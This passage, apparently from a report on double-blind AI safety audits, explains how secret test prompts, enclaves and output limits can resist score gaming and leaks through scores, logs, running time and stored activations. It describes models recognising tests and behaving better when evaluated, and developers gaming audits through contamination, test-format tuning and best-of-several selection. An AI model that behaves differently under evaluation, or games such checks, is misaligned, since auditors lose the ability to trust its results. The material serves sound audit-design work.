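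This assumes that the committed model is the one that runs. The commitment has to cover everything that shapes a response, including the weights, the inference code, any standing instructions to the model and any filters on its output. Otherwise, a developer that sees the prompts could leave the weights alone and add a filter that blocks the bad answers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), which studies audits of online platforms, builds a similar condition into its theory by assuming that a platform cannot change its answer to a query it has already answered. In practice, an auditor has to enforce that condition, and attestation of the complete system is one way to do it.

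A developer could also get around the freeze by reading the code, refusing to approve it, tuning the model and committing to the new version. The auditor can't undo the disclosure, but it can record each refusal and report it with the final result.

Repeated attempts are a problem even without tuning. A model that fails on 1% of the pool has about a 5% chance of a clean result on 300 new prompts. If the developer can try again with a new draw each time and publish only its best result, it has an even chance of getting at least one clean result in 14 attempts. Repetition helps the warhead inspector because the host has to pass every round, but it helps the developer if a single pass is enough. The two sides therefore need to agree on the number of attempts before the first draw.

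### Failures beyond the test

The spot-check formula applies only to failures that the approved code can detect. If the code asks single questions and compares the responses with an answer key, no choice of prompts will reveal a model that becomes dangerous after an hour of conversation. Glaser and colleagues raise the same problem with a rival method of inspecting warheads, which checks a short list of agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. They note that once the two sides have set the thresholds, the host knows exactly which ways of diverting material the inspector will miss. A developer that has read the audit code can likewise work out which kinds of failure it will miss, even if the prompts are secret.

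The formula also provides no information about a model that was never audited. The enclave can prove which model was tested, but customers normally use a copy on the developer's servers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) analyses a platform that gives the auditor access to a compliant model while serving a different one to the public. The auditor has to compare the two models' answers and decide whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

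If the two models give different answers to 1% of prompts, a spot check of 300 random prompts has a 95% chance of finding at least one difference. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, one difference would be strong evidence of substitution. But language models often vary their answers at random, so the auditor would need many more comparisons to distinguish a substituted model from ordinary variation.

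## What a developer can gain from knowing the code

A spot check with secret prompts measures how often a model fails the approved test. The result can still overstate how well the model performs for customers. A developer can cause this in several ways, most of which don't require seeing the prompts.

An audit score can exceed a model's real performance for four reasons:

reported score = real performance + known items + tuning + recognition + selection

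The developer may know some of the items in advance, or it may have tuned the model to this kind of test. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) makes the same distinction, calling the first "contamination" and the second "biased overtraining". The model may also recognise the test and respond differently, or the developer may have entered several versions of the model and reported only the best score. Adding these gains together is a simplification because they can overlap. For example, a model trained on imitations of a test may also recognise the real one more easily.

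| Source of the gain | What the developer needs | Effect of hiding the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Known items | Particular prompts or answers | Prevents it, unless near-copies are already public |
| Tuning | The kind of task, its format and the scoring rule | None, if the code shows these |
| Recognition | Nothing, though fixed text in the code helps | Small, since the model still reads the prompts |
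| Selection | Scores from several attempts | None, though the auditor can count the attempts |

If the audit tests for a dangerous ability, the developer wants a low score, and the same four things can make the score too low.

### Known items

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the first gain by contaminating models on purpose. They trained dozens of small language models from scratch and added between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, to the training text. With up to 10 copies, the models solved almost none of the problems, about the same as models of this size that had never seen the test. At about 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum.

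The models had not learned any mathematics. Their scores fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, no matter how many copies of the original problems the models had seen.

Memorised answers were also fragile. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models with 10 copies or fewer. Long solutions broke down more easily than short ones. The running example asks for a single letter or number, the easiest kind of answer to memorise, so it is a poor design if its prompts leak. An auditor that asked for full worked solutions would lose less from a leak but would need a more complicated scoring program.

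The thresholds may not apply to commercial models. The largest model in the study had 344 million parameters, and 100 copies of MATH made up about 2% of its training text. The same 100 copies would be a tiny share of a leading model's training text, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that extra training on fresh text diluted the effect. But larger models gained more from any given number of copies. Ten copies had little effect, but that is reassuring only about accidental contamination, because a developer that wants to cheat can use many more.

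Hiding the prompts removes this gain only if the prompts are new. In its review of the ways a test can contaminate a model, *BAITBENCH* (2026) includes test items that are near-duplicates of training material, and notes that exact-match filters miss paraphrases. If an auditor adapts its 1,000 questions from a textbook, the model may already have been trained on similar ones, even if nobody leaked the auditor's questions.

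### Tuning to the kind of test

*Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) treats the test prompt (the task description and worked examples that surround each item) as a possible leak separate from the items. In an audit with open code, the developer may read this prompt.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows how much a model can gain from practising a task without seeing the test items. The paper compares 56 base models (models without the later training that produces a chatbot) on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. For the same amount of computing power, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

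The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Most developers keep their training data secret, so this comparison could only suggest that the newer models had been trained on more practice material. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore recreated the gap by training copies of the older models on such material. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When both groups were given the same further training on it, the lead disappeared again.

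Another of their experiments is even closer to the case of disclosed code, because it changed only the format. Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) and HellaSwag (common sense), usually test which answer the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had almost no lead under this method, but they led by 12 and 11 points when the researchers presented the same questions with four lettered options. On MMLU, removing the lettered options cut the lead from about 7 points to less than 1. Memorised items can't easily explain this, since the questions stayed the same. The newer models were mainly better at multiple-choice tests, and a developer that reads the audit code learns whether it needs to prepare for one.

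Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this practice as misconduct. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage there. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

Tuning a model to an audit is useful only if it improves something besides the score. Suppose a developer learns from the code that the auditor will check whether the model refuses requests for help with weapons. The developer might train the model to refuse such requests in any wording and at any point in a conversation. The model would then be safer before the audit began, and its score would rise for that reason. If the model learns to refuse only single questions in the auditor's format, its score will rise just as much, but it may still help with weapons when asked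 in other ways.

One way to tell the two apart is to give every model the same practice and see whether the gain survives. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied this check to models trained for mathematical reasoning. They trained each model first on a single question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's other questions without the answers, where they rewarded each response that agreed with the model's own most common answer. In published results, the specialised versions of one 7-billion-parameter model led the original by an average of 27%. After equal practice, the average lead almost disappeared, and the original beat several of the specialised versions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model, kept its advantage. By this check, much of the specialised versions' lead came from familiarity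 with the task, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill had improved at reasoning.

Wang and Heckel checked whether practising on a test's own questions inflates the score. They trained on one half of a benchmark and tested on the other, and the scores on the two halves were very close.

They also found that a test can understate a model's ability. On a test of medical diagnosis, base models scored poorly until they had practised the task, after which their accuracy was comparable to that of human doctors. An auditor looking for a dangerous ability could easily make the same mistake and judge a model safer than it is because the model is unfamiliar with the test format. A developer that knows the format could then gain by not preparing its model for it.

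Giving every model the same practice before a test is hard to arrange in an audit. The two sides could agree on a public practice set and have the developer train on it before committing to the model, but the audited model would then differ slightly from the one on sale. The results would also depend on which practice set they chose. In Wang and Heckel's tests, switching training sets changed a model's accuracy by more than 16%. Results from their own method varied by less than 1%, but that method changes the weights and needs the hidden prompts, so it would have to run inside the enclave. The developer would then have to approve much broader code than a loop that sends prompts to the model.

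An easier check is to look at performance on other tasks. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar prompts. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks.

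A private test set doesn't prevent tuning of this kind. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the competition built around the ARC-AGI puzzles, concludes that models now overfit to the first two versions of the benchmark, even though official scoring uses private tasks. It attributes this to the public practice tasks being too similar to the private ones. As evidence, the report describes a model that used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning, although the test software had given it only grids of numbers and hadn't mentioned ARC-AGI or colours. The report can't determine whether the overfitting was deliberate, and the example doesn't show how many points the model gained.

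Tuning can also begin during pretraining. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores general training text by its similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the top 10%. A developer could do the same with an auditor's published examples. A handful of mock questions would probably be too few, but the 12,000 public practice prompts for AILuminate might be enough. Mock questions should still match the real ones only in format. For example, if the secret test covers biology, the mock file should not ask which animal is a mammal.

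### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, the audit score will overstate how well it behaves with customers, even if the developer never intended this.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for this distinction inside six models. For each model, it trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to separate test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use. The probe's AUROC is the chance that it rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary prompt, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. In all six models, the probe scored above 0.7 on at least one layer.

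This does not measure how often models act on the difference. A probe can detect information that has no effect on the response, and it may pick up superficial differences between two sets of prompts. Other evidence comes from what models write. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites research in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and often identified their exact purpose. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported evaluation awareness in their own models, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* notes that these reports use different measures, so they give no single reliable rate to apply to an audit. The problem may grow, since evaluation awareness appears to increase with model size.

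Audit code can make recognition easier if it adds the same text to every prompt. Such text includes templates, system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message) and descriptions of the tools available to an agent. Suppose the auditor in the running example adds an instruction:

```
intro = "This is a biology test. Reply with one letter."

for i = 1 to 1000:
    response = model(intro + prompts[i])
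```

The model now receives the same unusual sentence 1,000 times. The developer has read that sentence in advance, so it knows a feature that appears in every test prompt but in few customers' messages. Volkswagen's engineers may have had similar knowledge of the official emissions test.

The auditor can move introductory text from the code to the hidden inputs, so that the developer sees only `intro = [HIDDEN]`. The auditor can also have the code choose at random among many introductions. The developer then cannot prepare for a particular sentence, and no single phrase identifies the whole test.

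Hiding fixed text, such as introductions and tool descriptions, makes the code harder to review. A hidden introduction could turn a biology test into a request to recite training data, and a hidden tool description could contain instructions to use a harmless tool for something else. The developer can reduce the risk by requiring plain text with a maximum length, and by insisting on seeing the tools' code even if their descriptions are secret. In the running example, where the output is a single accuracy figure, a hidden introduction adds little risk because the prompts could already contain the same words. Hiding the fixed text is a bigger problem in an agent harness, where a reviewer can learn much of what the agent will do from that text.

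The model still sees any text that is hidden from the developer. A question with four lettered options looks like a test whatever comes before it, and the model in *ARC Prize 2025* recognized its test from grids of numbers alone. Auditors can do more by making the prompts resemble ordinary use, for example by running the audit with the system prompt from the developer's own product, which the developer could supply as its own secret input. An auditor with access to activations could also run a probe inside the enclave to measure how test-like each prompt seems to the model, then compare the model's scores on the most and least test-like prompts.

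### Picking the best of several attempts

Every score depends partly on luck. If the model in the running example has a true accuracy of 70%, the choice of 1,000 questions will typically move its score up or down by about 1.4 points. A developer that can enter several versions and publish only the best score can benefit from this error.

Singh and colleagues found this on Chatbot Arena. In early 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 private model versions on the main leaderboard. Google had 10 there between January and March. The website let a small group of companies test privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. It also didn't guarantee that the version on its leaderboard matched the one available to customers.

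To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was well within the margin of error, which is why a company can benefit from having two entries. Two different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated larger numbers of entries but reported the results inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. The live experiment is more reliable evidence, though it covers only two pairs. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise.

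The same effect occurs in the running example. Suppose 27 versions each have a true accuracy of exactly 70%, and their errors are independent. The highest score will average nearly 73%, about 3 points too high. If the pass mark is 72%, each version has about a 9% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 27 passes is about 92%, even if the developer knows none of the questions.

If all 27 versions answered the same 1,000 prompts, the errors would not be fully independent, because similar models make many of the same mistakes. The developer would then gain less from luck. Drawing new prompts for every attempt protects against leaks, but it also makes the errors more independent, so the developer gains more from trying again.

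Selection can also find a version that is more accurate. If the versions' true accuracies varied by as much as their random errors, the highest-scoring of 27 versions would score about 4 points above the average, and about half of that difference would come from higher true accuracy.

To remove the luck, the auditor can test the chosen version again on fresh prompts and report only the second score. The ARC-AGI competition adopted a similar rule after reusing its private tasks too heavily. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), four competitions had used the same 100 tasks, and participants had received about 10,000 scores on them. In the 2025 competition, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), entrants saw their scores on 120 tasks after each submission, but a separate 120 decided the final ranking after the competition closed. Separate sets also help because repeated scores can leak information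 about the questions and answers.

Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to a fixed number of private versions, for example three at a time. An auditor with secret prompts can easily apply such rules, since the developer can't take the test without the auditor. But the developer could hire several auditors and publish only the most favourable report, unless the auditors share a record of the tests they have run.

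### Approval as a veto

A developer that reads the code before approving it can also influence which tests are run. Suppose its own tests show that its model becomes unsafe in long conversations. It could refuse code that sends follow-up questions and approve code that sends only single questions. The audit would then produce an accurate score, valid hashes and a valid attestation report, but from a test that could not detect the problem.

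A developer can avoid a bad result as effectively by narrowing the audit code as by refusing to run it. If a dangerous ability appears in 1% of attempts at a prompt, an auditor that makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. If the developer agrees to only one attempt, citing cost, the chance falls to 1%. A developer could also keep asking for changes until it has released the model, when a bad result would be too late to affect the release decision.

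Hidden inputs limit the developer's power to veto tests. A developer that could read the 1,000 questions could object to the ones its model gets wrong, but a developer that sees only the loop has to accept or reject the whole type of test. Widely used code limits the veto further, because a developer that has already approved a loop for one auditor will find it hard to explain why another auditor can't use it.

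Developers have good reasons to want a veto. An audit could expose their weights and other trade secrets, and Beers and Toner also count user privacy as a legitimate concern. But the tests most likely to find hidden problems, such as those that examine a model's activations or give it tools, also need the broadest code. An outsider may be unable to tell whether a developer rejected such a test to protect its weights or to avoid the result.

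A developer can also benefit from agreeing to a double-blind audit. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that it offers a stronger endorsement than an ordinary audit, because nobody can suspect that the questions leaked. However, this incentive is weakest when the developer expects to fail.

Beers and Toner argue that privacy technology has left developers without a conclusive excuse for refusing access, and that the law should provide a backstop. In every deployment they knew of, OpenMined's process let the model's owner approve or deny each research question. They point to the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which US senators announced in December 2021. It would require social media companies to give internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. A similar law for AI could let a public body decide which audits a developer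 must accept.

Their claim about excuses goes too far, because approved code can still leak secrets and PySyft has had a serious security flaw. A public body that could overrule a developer would need staff able to review the code as carefully as the developer does. The law would also have to settle who pays if the weights leaked anyway.

Beers and Toner also support a legal *safe harbour*, which would protect auditors from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. This would help people who test a model through its public API without the company's permission, but it would do little for an auditor whose code has to run next to the weights, because the enclave runs only code the developer has approved.

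Redacting part of the audit code would also weaken the veto, because a developer can't object to a scoring method it can't see.

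## What approved code can reveal about the inputs

Keeping inputs secret prevents item-level gaming only as long as the developer can't learn what they are. Most audits give the developer outputs that depend on the inputs, usually a score and often others, such as mock questions or a log of the run. If these outputs reveal enough about the inputs, the developer can prepare for the next audit almost as well as if it had read the prompts.

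### Noninterference

Security researchers call the ideal *noninterference*, which means that what an outsider observes does not depend on the secret. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) gives a formal definition. *M* is the program, *h* and *h′* are any two values of the secret, and *ℓ* is the input that is not secret. The program is noninterferent if, for every choice of these,

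*M*(*h*, *ℓ*) = *M*(*h′*, *ℓ*)

In the running example, *h* is the prompt file with its answer key, and *ℓ* includes the developer's own model. Under noninterference, the developer would see the same result even if the auditor replaced all 1,000 questions. The accuracy figure would be the same for an easy test and a hard one, which would make it useless. An audit that reports a meaningful score to the developer therefore can't be noninterferent.

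Many programs that people consider secure leak some information about their secret inputs. Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, give password checking as an example. A login page has to respond differently to the right password and a wrong one, so each rejected guess rules out one possibility. Each leak is tiny, but *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) points out that someone with enough attempts can learn the whole password.

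An auditor can reveal less about its prompts by keeping the result to itself, which the 2026 procedure allows. If the developer receives no result and can observe nothing else about the run, it learns nothing about the prompts from that run. This protection ends when the auditor publishes its findings, and a developer that never learns the result can't fix the problems the audit found.

### Counting the bits

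Since some leakage is unavoidable, the two sides need a way to measure it. *Quantitative information flow* is the branch of security research that does this, usually in bits. If an output can take *N* different values, it carries at most log₂ *N* bits. The count is zero only when the program is noninterferent. For the 1,000 questions in the running example, the limits are:

| What the developer receives | Possible values | Most it can carry |
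|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| Accuracy in whole percentages | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Exact accuracy | 1,001 | 10 bits |
| Exact accuracy in ten categories of 100 questions | 101¹⁰ | 67 bits |
| A right-or-wrong mark for every question | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits |
| Every response, at 500 tokens each | Practically unlimited | About 8 million bits |

The last figure assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. In practice, full responses reveal the prompts, because a model usually repeats or paraphrases the question it is answering.

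These are upper limits, and a score usually carries less. If the developer already knows that its model gets about 70% of such questions right, it expects a score within a few points of that. The exact score then carries about 6 bits on average.

These limits set a minimum number of scores that a developer would need to reconstruct the answer key. If every answer is yes or no and the developer can't predict any of them, the key contains 1,000 bits. Each exact score reveals just under 10 bits at most, so the developer needs at least 101 of them. Rounding scores to whole percentages raises the minimum to 151. With four possible answers to each question, the key contains 2,000 bits and the minimum is 201 exact scores. A real attack would need many more, because few scores reveal the maximum number of bits. Even the complete key would not reveal the questions.

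*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) argues that the usual average measures of leakage give poor guarantees against an attacker who gets a single guess at the secret. Suppose faulty audit code prints the whole 1,000-bit key in 1% of runs and nothing in the rest. It leaks about 10 bits per run on average, roughly the same as an exact score. But after one run the developer has a 1% chance of holding the entire key, whereas a single score gives the developer practically no chance of guessing it.

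A safer measure is the *capacity*, the largest leak possible whatever the developer already believes about the secret. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) cites a theorem that one form of capacity limits the leak for any kind of guess an attacker might make. Under this limit, seeing the exact accuracy figure can make the developer at most 1,001 times as likely to guess a secret correctly.

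Releasing only a score protects a long secret well, such as the full answer key, but it doesn't protect a short one, such as which of 20 subjects the test covers. The developer can run its own model on public questions in all 20 subjects and compare the results with the released score. If the model gets 62% in biology and more than 80% in everything else, a released score of 61% suggests a biology test. An auditor that wants to hide the subject should release only a pass or fail, or combine several subjects in one score.

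### Repeated scores

Bit counts also help show how soon a prompt set stops being a reliable test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies *holdout sets*, data that researchers set aside to test a model after training it. An auditor's secret prompts are a holdout set. If researchers keep adjusting a model in response to its holdout scores, they gradually fit it to the quirks of that set, even if they never look at the data.

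Part of their analysis uses a simple rule. Suppose a test has at most a probability *β* of giving a misleading result for any model chosen without knowledge of the test. If the developer has received *k* bits about the test before choosing its model, the probability is at most:

2ᵏ × *β*

With 1,000 randomly drawn prompts, a standard formula gives at most about a two-in-a-billion chance that a model's score will be ten points too high. If the developer has seen one exact score on the same prompts, the limit rises to two in a million. After two exact scores it is about 0.2%, and after three the formula guarantees nothing. Releasing about 20 pass-or-fail verdicts would also raise the limit to 0.2%. These are worst-case figures, and an ordinary developer would do less damage.

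Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how an entrant could attack a competition on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions where entrants see the test questions but not the answers. The entrant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept set agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages, so the combined entry scores well without using any knowledge of the subject.

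Hiding the prompts doesn't stop this, because the attack uses only the scores. A developer could submit models that give arbitrary but repeatable answers and combine the ones that happen to score better in the same way. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 100 exact scores would raise the result of pure guessing to about 57%, and 1,000 would raise it to about 71%. An auditor would notice a product that answers at random. But a developer that makes small changes to a real model and keeps those that raise its score is doing something similar, perhaps without meaning to, and is much harder to spot.

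Kaggle's main protections were limits on how often entrants could submit and, to some extent, on how precisely it reported scores. Rounding was a weak protection because the attack works as long as the reported score is within 1/√*n* of the true one, where *n* is the number of questions. For 1,000 questions that is about three percentage points, so an auditor that rounds scores to whole percentages discloses fewer bits but doesn't prevent the attack.

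Blum and Hardt's solution, the *Ladder*, releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. This stops the entrant from learning anything from small, random changes in the score. For *t* submissions and a margin *η*, the whole exchange carries at most this many bits:

(1/*η* + 2) × log₂(4*t*/*η*)

With a margin of five points, the Ladder reveals at most about 285 bits over 100 submissions, while exact scores could reveal nearly 1,000. The Ladder's advantage grows with the number of submissions. For 1,000 submissions, its limit is about 360 bits, while exact scores could reveal nearly 10,000.

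Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 answers. Kaggle's method soon reported scores far better than chance, while a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin kept the error small. When they applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, only a few places in the top ten changed, so honest entrants would have lost little.

The Ladder is less suitable for a safety audit. Because it repeats the best score so far, it would hide that a new version of a model was less safe than the last one. The auditor could give the true score only to a regulator, but any public warning would also inform the developer. Entrants can also weaken the Ladder by using several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.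 An auditor knows who its clients are, but it would have to count all of a developer's models together, along with tests by any other auditor using the same prompts.

The reusable holdout from Dwork and colleagues may suit audits better, because it compares the secret set with one the developer can see. An auditor with both public practice prompts and secret ones could use it as follows:

1. The developer reports its model's score on the practice prompts, for example 72%.
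2. The enclave calculates the score on the secret prompts.
3. If the two scores are within about four points of each other, the enclave only confirms the practice score.
4. If they differ by more, the enclave releases the secret score with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the auditor stops using the secret prompts.

The enclave also adds noise to the four-point threshold, so the developer can't work out the secret score from the exact point where the response changes. A developer with an accurate practice score learns little more than a "yes", while one that has trained heavily on the practice prompts will have an inflated score and will quickly use up the budget.

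Dwork and colleagues tested a reusable holdout set on invented data with random labels, so no model could truly beat 50% accuracy. An analyst picked attributes that happened to match the labels in both the training and holdout data, then combined 500 of them into a model. The model's accuracy appeared to be over 63% on an ordinary holdout set, while the reusable version gave a valid estimate. This was a severe test because the analyst had checked 10,000 attributes against the holdout set, far more than an auditor would allow.

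The mathematical guarantees are harder to use. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the reusable holdout can handle only a number of bad hypotheses proportional to the square of the holdout set's size. The constants in the theorem are also large. The auditor would need about 1.1 million secret prompts to guarantee scores within ten points over 20 tests, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. The Ladder's guarantee is also too weak for a small test. With 1,000 prompts, 100 submissions and a five-point margin, it allows errors of more than 30 points. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment than their proof requires, and these still worked.

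For an auditor with only 1,000 prompts, a strict limit on runs is therefore more dependable than either method. PySyft can enforce such a limit, and its output policies can also restrict which fields leave the server, releasing the total while withholding the marks for individual questions. The auditor should retire the prompts after a few runs. Using fresh data for every round is still the simplest safe approach, and Dwork and colleagues describe it as the only one known before their work.

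### The text of the code

Noninterference concerns what a program does when it runs. An auditor can also leak information in the way it writes the program, because whoever writes audit code has usually seen the prompts. Consider this version of the running example:

```
items = load("pathogens_malay_v3.csv")   # checked by virologists
marks = grade(items, accept = ["A", "B", "C", "D"])

release {"pathogen_accuracy": average(marks)}
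```

The developer learns the subject, the language, the answer format and the fact that this is the third version of the test. None of this is needed to check that the code is safe. The auditor could submit the following instead:

```
items = load(INPUT_1)
marks = grade(items, accept = INPUT_2)

release {"result": average(marks)}
```

A reviewer can still see that the program releases one number. The developer doesn't need to see the hidden list of accepted answers, but may want a limit on it, such as a maximum length for each answer.

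Scoring rules need particular care. If the code marks a response as dangerous when it contains certain chemical names, those names are effectively part of the answer key and should go into the hidden inputs. Fields, limits and imported packages can also hint at a test's subject or format. A column for a patient's age suggests a medical test, a response limit of five tokens suggests multiple choice, and a test that loads a chemistry library is unlikely to be about hate speech.

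A carelessly labelled prompt file could give away the subject of an audit even if the auditor has removed every clue from its code. Dataset labels are easy to overlook because they aren't part of the program. In OpenMined's PySyft example, each dataset has a name and a description, and other users of the server can list the datasets.

Auditors don't always need to hide the general subject of their inputs. The 2026 technical report, for example, lists the hazards that the AILuminate prompts covered. Auditors have more reason to hide narrow details, such as a specific pathogen or an unusual way of disguising a request.

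Even if the code uses neutral names, the developer will still see whether the audit uses single questions or conversations, and whether it reports the average mark or the worst one. The auditor can redact some of the scoring with the allowlist method described earlier. It can also use a general program with many optional features, so the code doesn't reveal which ones the hidden settings switch on, but the developer would then be approving a wider range of tests.

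### Mock data

Mock assets are a more direct risk because they are supposed to resemble the real ones. An auditor in a hurry might make a mock question by changing a few words in a secret one. The developer could then infer the real question's subject and style, and perhaps the reasoning it requires.

An auditor can keep mock prompts from revealing the secret ones by asking someone who has never read the secret prompts to write the mock ones from a description of the format. A program that fills each field with random words would also be enough to test whether the audit code runs. Random words would not test a subtle scoring rule, so the auditor should check the rule separately on its own machines, using real questions and a public model.

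The mock data should include one prompt at the agreed maximum length, or the real run may fail on a prompt longer than any the code was tested with. If the auditor instead copies the lengths of all 1,000 real prompts, the developer can compare the pattern of lengths with public question sets.

For a test that only sends and receives text, naming a standard interface is safer than supplying mock data because it gives the developer no examples.

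### Error messages, logs and running time

Ordinary software produces a lot of information for the people who maintain it. When a program fails, it often prints the value that caused the failure. If Python expects a number and finds the name of a bacterium, for example, its error message is:

```
could not convert string to float: 'E. coli'
```

In an audit, an error message that quotes the input would put part of a secret file on an engineer's screen. The audit code should instead catch every error and return only a fixed code, such as "error 3". The developer's engineers may want more information if their model crashes, but they can usually try to reproduce the fault with invented prompts.

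Even a status code chosen from a fixed list reveals some information. A code that can report success or any of seven errors adds at most 3 bits to what each run reveals, and a developer that knows which prompts crash its model could learn something about the inputs from a crash. The auditor should therefore count failed runs towards the limit, because a developer could otherwise collect small amounts of information from runs that never produce a score.

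Logs can also reveal the inputs. A shared log like the one that Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues used in the 2024 trial can omit prompts and responses while recording who approved the code, which file hashes it used and when it ran. But the software that serves the model may keep its own log of incoming requests, as it would for ordinary customers. The auditor needs assurance that this log is switched off, or that it stays inside the enclave and disappears at shutdown.

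PySyft handles permission failures well. According to OpenMined's documentation, a user without permission to see the private data gets a result calculated from mock data, with a notice that the data was mock, so they learn only that they lack permission.

Running time can reveal more than the score. If an audit takes up to an hour and the developer can see the running time to the nearest second, there are 3,600 possible values, or nearly 12 bits. Longer prompts and responses take more time, so the running time roughly indicates how much text the model processed. Progress reports can reveal even more, because a counter that shows when each batch of 50 prompts finishes gives a separate time for each of the 20 batches.

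Code that stops early makes this worse. If an auditor saves money by ending the test at the first dangerous response, the developer could estimate from the running time how many prompts its model had handled safely.

The auditor can remove most of this information by using a fixed number of batches and releasing the result at a time agreed in advance, such as two hours after the start. If the run finishes early, the enclave holds the result until then. Adding dummy prompts would also hide the real number of questions. These measures take extra computing time and cover only what the software reports. Someone who can measure the machine's memory use or network traffic may still learn something about the inputs.

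### Stored activations

Some audits record a model's activations as well as its responses. Activations can reveal the prompts that produced them, even though they look like meaningless numbers. If a developer asks to keep them for its own research or to check a surprising result, the auditor should treat this as a request for the prompts.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions about how developers build and train language models, two different prompts almost never lead to identical activations at the last token. A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs. The proof relies on the smoothness of the model's calculations, which implies that the weights for which two prompts would give identical activations make up a vanishingly small share of all possible weights.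 Ordinary training has zero probability of landing on them. The researchers also made billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with identical activations.

Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses this to reconstruct a prompt exactly. A language model processes a prompt from left to right, so its activations at the first position depend only on the first token. SIPIT tries possible first tokens until the model's activations match the recorded ones. It then keeps that token and searches for the second in the same way. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 5 million trials, whereas the number of possible prompts has 470 digits.

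SIPIT requires the activations at every position in one layer and the ability to run the model. Most outsiders would lack the weights needed to run it, but a developer has its own. Recovering the prompt from the last position alone is possible in principle, though Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which uses the activations at every position of the last layer, also stresses that each set of activations has only one correct answer and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

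Rounding the activations might not protect an auditor's prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues say that rounding can give two prompts the same activations, so their proof no longer applies. But their result doesn't show how much rounding would be enough, and the developer could still narrow a prompt down to a few candidates.

Next-token probabilities can also reveal the prompt. After each token, a model calculates how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next, and some tests use these probabilities for scoring. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes a second language model trained to reconstruct the prompt from these probabilities. It often recovered text very similar to the original, and sometimes the exact wording.

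The best protection is to process the activations inside the enclave and release only a short result. For example, the approved code could run a linear probe on each prompt and report the share of prompts it flagged. Averaging the raw activations over all 1,000 prompts would make any one prompt harder to recover, but the average would still contain 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each. It could therefore carry up to 65,536 bits, compared with 10 for an accuracy figure.

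The enclave should also delete activations that nobody requested. These include the *KV cache*, a temporary store of intermediate values that lets a model generate each new token without reprocessing the whole prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues name a leaked cache as one way an attacker could obtain what SIPIT needs.

### The developer's inference code

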